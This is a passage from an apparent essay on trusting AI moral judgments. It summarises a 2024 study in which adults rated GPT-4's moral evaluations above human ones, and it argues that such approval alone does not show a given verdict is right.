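People may trust such explanations too readily. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them which came from people and which from GPT-4. The adults rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. The researchers worry that people will accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. The ratings show that readers approved of GPT-4's moral writing, but the sister would still need some other reason to think its verdict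 on the two replies was right.
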